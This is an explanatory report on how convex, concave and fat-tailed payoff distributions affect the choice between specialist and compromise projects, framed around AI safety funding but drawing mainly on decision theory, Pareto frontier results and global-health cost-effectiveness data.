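# When fat-tailed payoffs favor extreme bets over compromise in AI safety strategy

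## What do convex, concave and fat-tailed mean in a choice of strategy?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People who fund or do this work have limited money and time, and they often choose between an option that is outstanding in one respect and one that is fairly good in several. The better choice depends partly on the shape of the payoffs, which mathematicians describe using the terms convex, concave and fat-tailed.

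Suppose a funder can make one grant and has three projects to choose from. The first is a theory program that is unlikely to succeed but could add a great deal to technical understanding. It would have almost no political effect. The second is a modest policy project that is popular with legislators but would add little to anyone's understanding of AI. The third would make moderate progress on both the technical and political sides. The third looks like the cautious choice, but we would need to know more about the payoffs to tell whether it is a good one.

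### The coin-flip test

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a simple test for such cases in a 2020 essay, *Convex and Concave Dispositions*. The test compares a coin flip between two options with a compromise midway between them. According to The Waiter's Pad's *Compromise or Coin Flip?* (2021), Buterin asked on Julia Galef's podcast, "would you take the compromise or the coin flip?" A curve is convex if a coin flip between two points on it beats their midpoint, and concave if the midpoint is better.

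The mathematics behind the test is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. For a convex function f and an uncertain quantity X, the average of f(X) is at least as large as f of the average:

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

The inequality reverses for a concave function, and its two sides are equal for a straight line. Two functions illustrate this, with A at 0 and B at 100.

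- With f(x) = x², the midpoint gives 50² = 2,500. The coin flip gives 0 or 10,000, which averages 5,000, twice as much.
- With f(x) = √x, the midpoint gives √50, or about 7.1. The coin flip gives 0 or 10, which averages 5.

The same functions show how good the odds must be before a gamble is worth taking. Under x², a 25% chance of reaching 100 is worth as much as a certain 50. Under √x, the chance must be about 71% to match a certain 50.

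One of Buterin's convex cases is a lockdown that is only half effective. In the textbook model of an epidemic, a disease that each patient passes to three others eventually infects about 94% of the population. A lasting lockdown that halves contacts still lets about 58% catch it, because each patient still infects 1.5 others. A coin flip between no lockdown and one that stops transmission is better, with an average of 47% infected. But for a less contagious disease, which each patient passes to 2.5 others, the half-effective lockdown is better, with 37% infected against an average of about 45% for the coin flip. Whether a problem is convex therefore depends on the numbers, and changing a single parameter can reverse the answer.

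Tax rates are a concave case. Economists usually estimate that the waste from a tax, meaning the trades people no longer make because of it, grows with the square of the rate. A 20% rate then wastes 400 units. A coin flip between no tax and a 40% rate wastes either nothing or 1,600 units, for an average of 800, twice as much as the steady 20% rate.

### Three places where curvature can sit

People who agree on the test can still talk past each other, because there are three different things in a decision that can bend.

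The value function is how much good someone assigns to each possible outcome or amount of resources. Most people's is concave in money: a second $10,000 helps a poor family less than the first did. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an online essay on decision theory, treats concavity in this sense as the definition of risk aversion, and takes the convex case to its limit with an agent whose utility doubles with every added unit of resources. Such an agent would stake everything it owned for ten more units at odds of only about 1 in 1,000, since ten doublings multiply its utility by 1,024. (The Kelly rule for sizing repeated bets rests on a concave function, the logarithm.)

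The response curve shows how much result a given amount of effort or money produces. In the lockdown example, the effort is the cut in contacts and the result is the number of people who escape infection. A theory program that needs six specialists in daily conversation may produce almost nothing with three.

The set of available options also has a shape, which this report describes as bulging outward or sagging inward because it uses convex and concave only for functions. Suppose the funder scores each project out of 100 for technical and for political progress, treating the scores as certain for the moment. The theory program gets 90 and 10, the policy project 10 and 90, and the middling project 35 and 35. No project beats another on one criterion without losing on the other, so all three lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier. A straight line between the theory program and the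 policy project passes through 50 and 50. The middling project falls short of that line, so the frontier sags inward. If it scored 65 and 65 instead, the frontier would bulge outward.

These three shapes are independent, and they can pull a decision in different directions.

- **Value function against option set.** A funder who simply adds the scores gets 100 from the theory program or the policy project and 70 from the middling one. Another funder thinks that technical and political progress are of little use without each other, and values a project at the square root of the product of its scores, which is a concave function. The theory program and the policy project are then worth √(90 × 10) = 30 each, and the middling project is worth 35. The frontier sags exactly as before, yet the middling project is now the best of the three.
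- **Value function against response curve.** Suppose results grow with the square of the money spent, and the funder values results by their square root. Doubling the budget quadruples the results and doubles the value. The two curvatures cancel, and the funder should be indifferent between a coin flip and the midpoint. More generally, if results grow as money to the power a and value grows as results to the power b, value grows as money to the power ab. Only the product decides: the whole is convex if ab is above 1 and concave if it is below.
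- **Response curve against option set.** Each project may collapse on half its budget, which is a convex response curve. If the middling project scored 65 and 65 when fully funded, it would still beat both of the others for a funder who adds the scores. A convex response curve is a reason to fund something fully, and is silent on what that something should be.

This confusion appears in the comments under *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, where one participant links Buterin's essay, at first takes it to be about a very different question, the best setting of several inputs, and then finds the connection. The curvature of two agents' value functions determines which division of a shared hoard gives the highest total value. The total is highest somewhere in the middle if both functions are concave, and when one agent gets everything if both are convex. With 100 units and square-root values,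 an even split gives a total of 14.1, compared with 10 for giving everything to one agent. With squared values, the totals are 5,000 for an even split and 10,000 for giving everything to one agent.

### Fat tails and the tail index

So far the scores have been certain, but a long shot is a gamble. What matters then is how the possible results are distributed, above all in the tail, where outcomes are rare and very large. A distribution is fat-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially as the values grow. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, calls the same property heavy-tailed and warns that different fields use a dozen overlapping terms for it, often carelessly.

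The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the usual example of a thin tail. Each time the distance above the mean doubles, the chance of landing beyond it falls by a larger factor than the time before. The chance is about 1 in 44 beyond two standard deviations, about 1 in 32,000 beyond four, and less than 1 in a quadrillion beyond eight.

A lognormal quantity has a normally distributed logarithm and a fat tail. Schield explains in *Statistical Literacy and the Lognormal Distribution* that such quantities arise when many random influences multiply instead of adding up.

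The Pareto distribution has a fatter tail still. Above some minimum value m, the chance of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α)

where α is the tail index. With a tail index of 2, doubling the threshold cuts the chance to a quarter, and it does so every time, however far out one starts. With an index of 1.16 the chance only falls to about 45%. A lower index means a fatter tail. Nair and colleagues give the intuition with a comparison: it is much easier to meet someone with ten times the average income than someone of ten times the average height.

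The share of the total that the top 1% hold puts all three distributions on one scale.

| Distribution | Mean divided by median | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (height of US men) | 1.0 | 1.1% |
| Lognormal (fitted to US household income, 2017) | 1.4 | 6.6% |
| Lognormal, wider spread | 1.6 | about 9% |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 1.4 | 10% |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | 1.9 | 22% |
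| Pareto, tail index 1.16 (the "80/20 rule") | 4.0 | 53% |

The lognormal rows follow from Schield's result that the ratio of mean to median is enough to fix the top share of any lognormal. The Pareto rows come from a formula in Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*: the richest fraction P hold a share P^((α−1)/α) of the total. (Newman's own exponent describes the density of the distribution and is larger by 1 than the tail index.)

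The table also shows why the label "fat-tailed" is too coarse to settle a decision. The lognormal fitted to American incomes and the Pareto with index 2 have the same ratio of mean to median and similar top 1% shares, but the top 0.01% hold 0.19% of the total in Schield's lognormal and 1% in the Pareto. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, advise asking how heavy a tail is instead of whether it is heavy. Among the heavy-tailed measures of achievement they collected, the top 1% share ranges from about 4% to over 80%. They add that the gap between thin and fat tails can be modest in practice, though one of their figures understates it. They put the top 1% share at 3% to 3.7% for normally distributed output in ordinary jobs, but the spreads they report for those jobs imply about half that.

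In the Pareto rows, the gap between the mean and the median widens as the tail index falls. The median is 2^(1/α) times the minimum, so it stays below twice the minimum while the index is above 1. The mean is α/(α−1) times the minimum, so it grows without limit as the index approaches 1. Similarly, if 99 projects each achieve 1 unit and one achieves 1,000, the median is 1 and the mean is about 11. At an index of 1.16, only about one draw in ten exceeds the mean. A funder who has watched a handful of such projects will usually have seen results well below the true average, and may conclude that the whole class is poor.

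The variance is infinite at a tail index of 2 or below, and the mean is also infinite at 1 or below. The same thresholds appear in an appendix to *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). Any sample of real data has a finite average, but Newman explains that when the mean is infinite, that average is no guide to the next sample, because occasionally one enormous value will swamp everything before it. Newman estimates tail indices of about 0.8 for the intensity of wars and of solar flares, which puts both in this range. Real quantities have upper limits, so their means are finite, but if the limit is high enough, the mean depends almost entirely on where the limit lies, which is often unknown.

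Fat tails also change how very large totals arise. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) discusses subexponential distributions, a broad class of fat-tailed distributions that includes the lognormal and the Pareto. When the sum of several independent results from this class is extremely large, a single result almost always makes up nearly all of it. With normal distributions, an unusually large sum generally comes from several fairly high results.

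An option's outcomes can be fat-tailed whether the value function applied to them is convex or concave. Compare a grant that is certain to achieve 5 units with a long shot that has a 1% chance of achieving 1,000. The long shot averages 10 units, so a funder who values every unit equally should take it. A funder whose value function is the square root should take the safe grant, which has a value of 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the long shot. Fat tails can make the average outcome large even when typical outcomes are small, but whether to maximize that average depends on the value function.

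### A compromise option and a split portfolio

The funder in the example could also split the grant, giving half to the theory program and half to the policy project. People often call both this split and the middling project a compromise, but the two behave differently. A compromise option is a single option that scores moderately well on several criteria. A split portfolio, which investors call a barbell, divides a budget among options that are each extreme in a different way.

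| Use of the budget | Technical | Political | Sum | Square root of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the theory program | 90 | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| All to the policy project | 10 | 90 | 100 | 30 |
| All to the middling project | 35 | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| Split, if half the money buys half the result | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Split, if half the money buys a quarter of the result | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

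With proportional returns, the split portfolio beats the middling project under either way of valuing the outcome, because it provides the same balance and keeps the strengths of the two specialist projects. With sharply convex response curves, it is the worst choice in the table, because the funder has paid for two projects that are both too small to work. The value of splitting therefore depends on the response curve, whereas the value of the middling project depends on its quality, and so on the shape of the Pareto frontier.

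Much of the disagreement about compromise comes from using the word for both the middling project and the split portfolio. Someone who says that compromise wastes money may mean the middling project, and someone who replies that balance is prudent may mean the split portfolio. Both would be right on the figures in the fourth row of the table.

Fat tails widen the difference between partly funding a long shot and funding a compromise project. If returns are proportional to funding, giving a long shot half a grant preserves half of its expected payoff, including half of the part that comes from extreme outcomes. A project designed to be moderately good at everything may have no extreme outcomes.

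Some decisions can't be split. A large foundation can divide its budget and a research field can divide its people, but one researcher can seldom pursue two demanding agendas at full strength, and a legislature passes one version of a bill. In those last two cases, the only options are a coin flip between the extremes and the midpoint, so Buterin's test applies without changes.

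## Do fat tails make the middle of the Pareto frontier worse?

In the funder's example, the middling project lost to both specialists under simple addition because it scored 35 on each measure instead of 65. Those numbers were arbitrary. In a real field, the shape of the frontier depends on how scores are distributed across all the available projects. In *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) argued that the shape depends most on how fat the tails of those distributions are.

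### Three simulated frontiers

niplav's example is a list of projects to help wild animals. Each project has a score for popularity, meaning how much people would like it, and a score for effectiveness, meaning how much it would help the animals. niplav assumes that there is no way of converting one score into the other, and asks whether to choose a project that does decently on both or the best project on one. To find out, niplav drew scores at random and plotted the resulting options three times.

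- **Both scores normal.** The frontier bulges outward, and some options near the middle are good on both axes.
- **Both scores lognormal.** The frontier sags inward, and the options near the middle are poor compared with those at the ends.
- **Normal popularity, lognormal effectiveness.** The frontier looks almost straight, and niplav draws no firm conclusion.

In the first case niplav would choose something like sterilising stray dogs or developing less painful rodenticides. In the second case the candidates are stranger. One is buying Brazilian beef, which helps destroy rainforest and would be effective only if having fewer wild animals means less suffering. The other is a book of poetic short stories about how harsh wild animals' lives are.

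The post recommends a barbell for fat-tailed criteria. In a comment, the philosopher Stefan Schubert compared this to the advice in his book with Lucius Caviola that donors split their donations between a highly effective charity and a personal favourite.

### Why the tails decide the shape

The explanation begins with a single option that has two independent scores, x and y, drawn from the same distribution. The density f describes how common scores near a given value are, and any density can be written as f(x) = exp(−φ(x)), where a larger φ means a rarer score. Suppose the two scores add up to some large total s. The density of reaching that total with x on one axis and s − x on the other is

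f(x) · f(s − x) = exp(−[φ(x) + φ(s − x)])

The most likely split is therefore the one that minimizes φ(x) + φ(s − x), which we can find with the coin-flip test. If φ is convex, φ(s/2) is lower than the average of φ(x) and φ(s − x) for any uneven split, so an even split is the most likely. If φ is concave, an even split is the least likely, and the most likely split puts nearly everything on one axis. If φ is a straight line, all splits are equally likely.

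For the normal distribution, φ(x) is x²/2 plus a constant. This is convex, so a total of 6 is about 8,100 times as likely to come from 3 and 3 as from 6 and 0. For a Pareto distribution with tail index α, φ(x) is (α + 1) log x plus a constant. This is concave, so with an index of 1.5 and a minimum score of 1, a total of 100 is about 3,200 times as likely to come from 99 and 1 as from 50 and 50. The exponential distribution is the boundary between the two cases because its φ is linear.

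Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, proved that under mild conditions, as the total grows without limit, each score's share approaches exactly half if φ is eventually convex. If φ is eventually concave, one score makes up the whole total in the limit, and it is equally likely to be either. Frisch and Sornette (1997), in *Extreme deviations and applications*, had already derived the even split for any fixed number of scores under a somewhat stronger convexity condition, so it can also arise with more than two criteria.

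Taleb describes these same two patterns for very large sums. Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022) call them the "conspiracy principle" and the "catastrophe principle" in *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions*, a chapter of their book on heavy tails. Wierman illustrates them in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* with a class of 50 students. If the students' heights add up to about 300 feet, many of them are probably a little over six feet tall (a conspiracy). If they have 1,025,000 Instagram followers in total, one of them is probably a celebrity with about a million (a catastrophe). The same principle applies in niplav's problem, where the draws are the two scores of one project. A project with an outstanding total is good at both things when tails are thin, and exceptionally good at one thing when they are fat.

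Equally rare combinations of scores lie on curves where φ(x) + φ(y) is constant, and the Pareto frontier of a large batch of options roughly follows one of these curves. For normal scores the curves are circles, which bulge outward. For exponential scores they are straight lines, and for Pareto scores they are hyperbolas, which sag inward. In niplav's mixed case, one φ is convex and the other is mostly concave, so the curve sags among the more popular options and bulges among the more effective ones. This explains why the plotted frontier looked nearly straight.

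Strictly, the answer depends on the curvature of φ, not the fatness of the tail. Lehtomaa constructs a thin-tailed distribution, with density proportional to exp(−x − √x), in which large totals still come from one big score. The opposite mismatch matters more to funders. Every lognormal distribution is fat-tailed, but its φ turns concave only beyond a certain score, and for a narrow lognormal that score is far out. If the logarithm of the score has a standard deviation of 0.3, only about 1 option in 800 lies beyond that point. For this question, a field of a few hundred such projects would look thin-tailed.

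### A thousand options

Suppose a funder has 1,000 options with independent scores, and compares two of them. The specialist scores highest on one chosen axis. The balanced option is the one whose weaker score is highest.

In the median batch, a single draw has a 1 in 1,443 chance of beating the specialist's best score. The balanced option has to score well on both axes, and its chance of exceeding a given level on both is the square of its chance on one. Since 38 × 38 is about 1,443, a single draw has a 1 in 38 chance of beating the balanced option's weaker score. The comparison therefore depends on how much higher the 1-in-1,443 score is than the 1-in-38 score.

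| Distribution of each score | Balanced option: scores | Total | Specialist: scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 1.94 and 2.22 | 4.2 | 3.20 and 0 | 3.2 |
| Narrow lognormal (log standard deviation 0.3) | 1.79 and 1.95 | 3.7 | 2.61 and 1 | 3.6 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 3.64 and 4.33 | 8.0 | 7.27 and 0.69 | 8.0 |
| Wide lognormal (log standard deviation 1) | 6.94 and 9.22 | 16 | 24.5 and 1 | 25 |
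| Pareto (tail index 1.5, minimum 1) | 11.3 and 17.9 | 29 | 128 and 1.6 | 129 |

With normal scores, the balanced option gives up little. It scores at least 1.9 on each axis, compared with the specialist's 3.2 on one axis, and its total is a third higher. With Pareto scores, the balanced option scores about 11 on its weaker axis, while the specialist scores 128 on one axis and has a total more than four times as large. With exponential scores, the two options tie exactly, as expected from the straight φ. With lognormal scores, they tie at a log standard deviation of about 0.4, so a funder who knows only that scores are lognormal can't tell which option to prefer.

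The option with the highest total may be neither of these two, but it follows the same pattern. For normal scores, the best total is typically about 4.5, and there is about a 1% chance that one score makes up more than nine-tenths of a total of that size. For the Pareto scores, the best total is typically about 206, and the chance is about 98%.

The example also shows why niplav recommends a barbell. Suppose the funder splits the budget between the two Pareto specialists, one for each axis, and half the money buys half the result. The split portfolio then scores about 65 on each axis, which beats the balanced option on both. With normally distributed scores, the same split gives 1.6 on each axis, and the balanced option beats it on both.

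All of this assumes that the funder can see the scores, but Rose Hadshar, commenting on niplav's post, doubted that anyone can identify the best options on either axis. Whether real projects have tails like those in the lower rows is also an empirical question. niplav offered the rule of thumb "charities are lognormal, markets are normal", but admitted having little evidence for the claim about markets.

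### What a weighted sum can choose

A funder who thinks technical progress is worth twice as much as political progress would rank options by a weighted sum, with weights of 2 and 1. On a plot of the two scores, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The funder slides this line outward and picks the last option it touches.

The last option the line touches must be a corner of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around all the points. Changing the weights tilts the line and may move the choice to another corner, but it can't move the choice to an option in a dent between two corners. The funder's middling project, with 35 and 35, sits in such a dent. Its weighted average is 35 whatever the weights, and either the theory program or the policy project always averages at least 50, so the middling project is never chosen.

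Some dents in the frontier come from chance alone. In *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis*, Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2011) proved that when scores are uniform between 0 and 1, a distribution with no tail, weighted sums can find on average between half and five-sixths of the frontier's members in a large batch. In their experiments the share was about 70%, so even in the conditions most favourable to compromise, about 30% of the undominated options can never maximize a weighted sum.

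When the tails are fat, the convex hull of a large set of random points tends to have few corners. Hart, Rinott and Weiss (2008) proved this in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies of Random Games, and the Vertices of Random Polygons*, while studying which strategies in a large random game can resist invasion by rare mutants, a question they found was tied to these hulls. As points are added, the expected number of corners grows without limit if the distribution's tail thins out exponentially or faster, but tends to four if it thins out more slowly, as for the lognormal and the Pareto. In a picture of 10,000 points, they counted 29 corners for the uniform distribution and 4 for the very fat-tailed Cauchy distribution.

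The theorem requires the two scores to be independent and to come from the same distribution. The count of four also requires that distribution to be symmetric, with equally fat tails on the good and bad sides. Lognormal and Pareto scores are not symmetric, since they can't fall below a minimum. But a funder cares only about the upper-right part of the hull, where both scores are good, and Hart and colleagues don't assume symmetry for that part. With fat tails, it shrinks to a single edge joining the best option on one axis to the best on the other. A funder who adds up weighted scores would then pick one of those two options, and the weights would determine which one.

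They again explain this intuitively with the catastrophe principle. The largest score on each axis is far higher than nearly all the others, and the option with that score usually has an unremarkable score on the other axis. The line joining the top options on the two axes therefore passes well above all the other options.

The theorem has two limits that matter in practice. It describes what happens as the number of options goes to infinity, and a field with 50 fundable projects may be far from that. Hart and colleagues also leave open the case where the two axes have different distributions, which is niplav's mixed case.

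The number of corners can grow slowly even if it grows without limit. *On sequences of convex records in the plane* (Godrèche and Luck, 2024) gives a formula for normally distributed points, which implies that the upper-right part of the hull has about four corners on average with 1,000 options and only about five with a million. For thin-tailed scores, a weighted sum can therefore select only a few corners between the two extremes, rather than a smooth range of compromises.

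### What the axes measure

niplav's argument has a weak point in its starting assumption that the two scores can't be compared. Whether an option is on the frontier depends only on its rank on each axis. Replacing every score by its logarithm, or by any other increasing function of it, leaves all the ranks alone and so keeps exactly the same options on the frontier. The shape of the frontier, on the other hand, can change completely. The logarithm of a lognormal score is normal, so niplav's sagging lognormal frontier would bulge if the axes were logarithmic. The first two pictures could show the same projects on different graph paper.

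The number of options on the frontier gives no information about the tails either. niplav describes the normal frontier as fairly large, but Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, point out that any problem with independent, continuous scores reduces to the uniform case when each score is replaced by its percentile. Whatever the tails, the frontier of 1,000 such options therefore has on average about 7.5 members with two criteria, 29 with three and 157 with five. With 20 criteria, only about one of the 1,000 options is worse than some other option on every criterion. So a funder who judges projects on many criteria without weighing them against each other can rule out almost none of them.

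One commenter on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* objected that someone who really can't convert between popularity and effectiveness shouldn't use a chart to decide, because drawing the chart already implies a scale for each axis, and other scales would suggest other conclusions. The commenter still agreed that fat tails discourage compromise when value is a linear function of both scores.

The objection is right about the shape of the frontier, but it requires the funder to know less than a full exchange rate. Godrèche and Luck note that stretching or shifting an axis evenly moves the hull along with the points, so the same options stay at its corners. An option in a dent therefore loses at every exchange rate. The funder does need to know that equal steps along the same axis are worth equal amounts, so that going from 10 to 20 units of effectiveness is as good as going from 110 to 120,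 and likewise for popularity. That is a reasonable assumption for the number of animals spared suffering, but it is harder to defend for popularity, since the millionth supporter of a policy probably adds less than the thousandth.

Uneven stretching can change which options are corners. Hart and colleagues prove that stretching both axes by the same increasing convex function can remove corners from the upper-right part of the hull but never adds any. Going from normal to lognormal scores is one such stretch, using the exponential function. A concave value function does the opposite and can turn options in a dent into corners.

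A concave value function helps the middle, but may not help it enough to win. Suppose the funder values each score at its square root and adds the results. In the Pareto row of the table, the balanced option is then worth 7.6 and the specialist 12.6. The specialist still wins because the square root of a Pareto score is another Pareto score with twice the tail index. In the wide lognormal row the gap nearly closes, with 5.7 for the balanced option and 5.9 for the specialist. A value function that levels off completely removes the tail on that axis. For example, a funder might want a project to be popular enough to avoid a backlash and not care about popularity beyond that.

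### Sums and products

Adding the scores makes sense if popularity and effectiveness are two separate goods, but often they aren't. In those cases the total effect is roughly the number of adopters times the effect per adopter, so a method that would prevent a great deal of harm achieves nothing if nobody adopts it.

When value is a product, its logarithm is a sum, since log(xy) = log x + log y. If the scores are lognormal, their logarithms are normal, so an even split is again the most likely way to reach a high value, and the balanced option is again the better one. In the wide lognormal row of the table, the product is 64 for the balanced option and about 24 for the specialist. More generally, Frisch and Sornette conclude that very large products come from factors of about the same size if the logarithms of the factors meet their convexity condition.

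Pareto scores don't meet that condition. The logarithm of a Pareto score has an exponential distribution, which is the boundary case, and the product in the table is 203 for both options. So multiplying the scores favours compromise if they are lognormal and is neutral if they are Pareto. The better choice could therefore differ between two fields whose tails look similar.

The success of niplav's barbell also depends on whether the scores multiply within each project or across the whole portfolio. Adoption multiplies within a project, because one method's popularity doesn't help another that nobody uses. The barbell then fails, since splitting money between a popular project and an effective one has no advantage, and the funder needs an option that is good at both. The barbell survives when the scores multiply across the portfolio, as when one project builds political goodwill that helps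 put another's research into practice. With wide lognormal scores and proportional returns, splitting the money between the two specialists then gives about 12.7 on each axis, for a product of about 160, compared with 64 for the balanced option.

In niplav's example, if popularity mainly determines whether anyone carries out a project, it multiplies that project's effectiveness. The beef and the short stories are then poor choices even with lognormal scores. The advice to go to extremes holds best when each project delivers its own kind of good without help.

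### Correlated scores

So far the two scores have been independent, so the best option on one axis is unlikely to be outstanding on the other. In practice, a capable team may do well on both. If the logarithms of the wide lognormal scores have a correlation of 0.5, the balanced option among 1,000 typically has scores of about 12 and 16, for a total of 28. The specialist's total is about 29, since its second score also rises. Without the correlation, the totals were 16 for the balanced option and 25 for the specialist, so a moderate correlation removes nearly all of the specialist's advantage.

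That result depends on the size of the batch. With a million options and the same correlation, the specialist is ahead by nearly a fifth, because normal-type dependence fades in the extremes. *Geometric criteria for identifying extremal dependence and flexible modeling via additive mixtures* (2025) illustrates this with simulated data. The very largest values on the two axes behave as if they were independent under normal-type dependence, but tend to occur together under another type, called logistic. We therefore can't infer from a correlation among ordinary projects whether the most effective project in a large field will also be among the most popular.

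The argument for extremes fails if the dependence between the two scores is strong enough. If the scores are always equal, the best option on one axis is also the best on the other, so there is no tradeoff. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) gives equality as the obvious case in which the principle of a single big jump, another name for the catastrophe principle, fails.

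Negative correlation has the opposite effect, and competition among funders can produce it. A comment under niplav's post points out that a frontier can sag because other people have already funded the projects that are good on both axes. Among the 1,000 options with normal scores, about 25 score above 1 on both axes. If earlier funders have taken all of these, no remaining option exceeds 1 on its weaker axis, but most specialists are still available. Splitting the budget between two of them gives about 1.6 on each axis if returns are proportional, which beats any remaining balanced option. The middle of the frontier can therefore be poor for a late funder even when every tail is thin.

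## How fat are the tails of research and charity, and of AI safety work?

When the thousand options in the comparison were lognormal, the better choice depended on how widely their scores were spread. We can estimate that spread from data in health, education and science, but claims about fat tails in AI safety are still mostly assumptions.

### Why the spread matters more than the label

A lognormal score equals its median multiplied by e^(σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable and σ is the standard deviation of the score's logarithm. When σ is small, e^(σZ) is close to 1 + σZ, so the score is approximately normal. If σ is 0.1, a result at Z = 3 is 1.35 times the median, and the normal approximation gives 1.30. The top 1% of results then account for 1.3% of the total, the same share as in a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. If σ is 1, a result at Z = 3 is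 20 times the median, but the approximation gives only 4. The top 1% then account for 9% of the total, and for 27% if σ is 1.7.

The mean of a lognormal is e^(σ²/2) times its median. We can therefore estimate σ from two numbers that most datasets provide:

σ = √(2 ln(mean/median))

### Health, education and climate programmes

The best-known data come from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2, 2006), which compares about 100 health programmes by the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) they avert per dollar. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to death or illness. The philosopher Toby Ord, who made these figures famous among donors, noted in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013) that the programmes range from 0.02 to 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. If donors funded them all equally, the top 20%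 would produce 80% of the benefit.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), collected similar data from other fields. The last column of the table applies the formula above to those figures.

| Programmes compared | Mean divided by median | Top 2.5% divided by mean | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries (107, DCP2) | 4.6 | 11 | 1.7 |
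| Public health in the UK (about 200) | 8 | 15 | 2.0 |
| US social programmes with positive results (about 300) | 4.4 | 16 | 1.7 |
| Schooling in poorer countries (41) | 11 | 20 | 2.2 |
| Cuts in greenhouse gases (about 20) | 2.3 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Schooling in the UK (a small set) | 1.04 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Three other datasets on health in poor countries give values between 1.3 and 1.9. Nearly all these fields therefore have values well above the level of about 0.4 at which the specialist and the balanced option tied.

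UK schooling is the exception, with a spread as small as that of the narrow lognormal. 80,000 Hours suggests this is because the set covers fewer kinds of programme and because most of its figures average many studies, which removes noise. Both reasons matter for the other rows. Narrowing the field from US social programmes as a whole to criminal justice programmes, for example, reduces σ from 1.7 to about 0.8, the value implied by a mean only 1.4 times the median. A funder who has settled on one narrow field therefore faces thinner tails than the headline figures imply.

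Some rows also depend on very few programmes. The top 2.5% of the 41 schooling programmes is a single programme, which accounts for nearly half the set's total. If that estimate is wrong, the spread is much smaller.

Harm can also be fat-tailed. About 70 of the 370 US social programmes did more harm than good, and the worst 2.5% of these were 18 times as harmful as the average harmful programme. Fat tails are therefore a reason to check for exceptional damage as well as to look for exceptional projects.

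### Lognormal or Pareto?

A lognormal distribution with σ just under 1.7 and a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.16 both fit the 80/20 rule, but the top 1% account for 26% of the total in the lognormal and 53% in the Pareto.

Dickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, fitted Pareto, lognormal and normal distributions to 93 programmes from the third edition of the same compendium. The Pareto fitted well, with a tail index of 1.11, but the lognormal fitted at least as well. The normal fitted badly. As one commenter objected, the title therefore overstates the result. This matters because the choice between Pareto and lognormal affects how much a funder gains by searching for the very best option.

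A sample of 93 is too small to estimate the tail index precisely. Dickens simulated 10,000 samples of that size with a true tail index of 1.1, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.27. One such sample can't reliably distinguish an index of 1.1 from one of 1.4, even though the top 1% share is 66% at 1.1 and 27% at 1.4.

### What remains after correcting for error

These figures are estimates, and random errors make estimates more spread out than the true values. Ord acknowledged this but argued that the gaps are too large to disappear. Even if the best programme is ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better, they still differ by a factor of 150. But few donors choose between the best programme and the worst. Someone who picks at random gets the mean on average, so the gap between the best and the mean is more relevant, and it is much smaller.

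Later scrutiny of DCP2's estimates for two programmes found errors at least as large as those in Ord's example. DCP2 credited insecticide-treated bednets with 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate was equivalent to about 6, a fifteenth as much. 80,000 Hours attributes most of the fall to errors in the original figure and some to donors having used up the best opportunities. DCP2 credited deworming with 333 DALYs per $1,000, and GiveWell now rates it about as cost-effective as bednets. 80,000 Hours calls that a tenfold fall, but its own figures imply more than fiftyfold.

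Dickens also simulated how such errors distort the tail index, by drawing true values from a Pareto-type distribution and multiplying each by a random error. The true index would have to be about 1.15 to produce the observed 1.11 if estimates are typically off by 50%, and about 1.8 if they are typically off by 100%. In a Pareto distribution, the top 1% of values make up 63% of the total at an index of 1.11, 55% at 1.15 and 13% at 1.8.

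For a lognormal we can make the correction by hand, because the variances of the logarithms add:

σ²(estimates) = σ²(true values) + σ²(errors)

If the estimates have a σ of 1.7, the true values have a σ of 1.6 when the error is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale (Dickens's 50%) and 1.4 when the error is 1. Correcting for the larger error lowers the top 1% share from 27% to 17% under the lognormal and from 63% to 13% under the Pareto, so the two distributions disagree much less after a large correction than before it.

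The size of the errors is uncertain. 80,000 Hours doubts that the DCP2 estimates' correlation with the truth is as high as 0.9, and tries 0.5 instead. If that is the correlation between the logarithms, the true σ is half the observed one, or about 0.85. Overall, 80,000 Hours judges that the best 2.5% of measurable programmes in a field are really 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, with the lower end more likely, rather than the 8 to 20 times in the raw data. For a lognormal, 3 to 10 times corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and 1.3.

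This brings charity much closer to the point where specialist and balanced options tie than the raw data suggested. With 100 options instead of 1,000, and the same spread on both criteria, they tie at a σ just under 0.5. So an outstanding score on one criterion is worth barely more than two good scores at the bottom of the corrected range, but much more at the top.

The data also miss some of the spread because they seldom cover research or lobbying, whose results are hard to measure. 80,000 Hours guesses that including such work would widen the gap between the best and the mean by another factor of 2 to 10. Smallpox eradication cost about $1.5 billion and has saved more than 100 million lives. Ord calculates that this is less than $15 per life, which is better than anything in DCP2. The data also compare types of programme, and Giving What We Can's *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness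 comparisons* explains that the organisation does not use them to show differences between charities.

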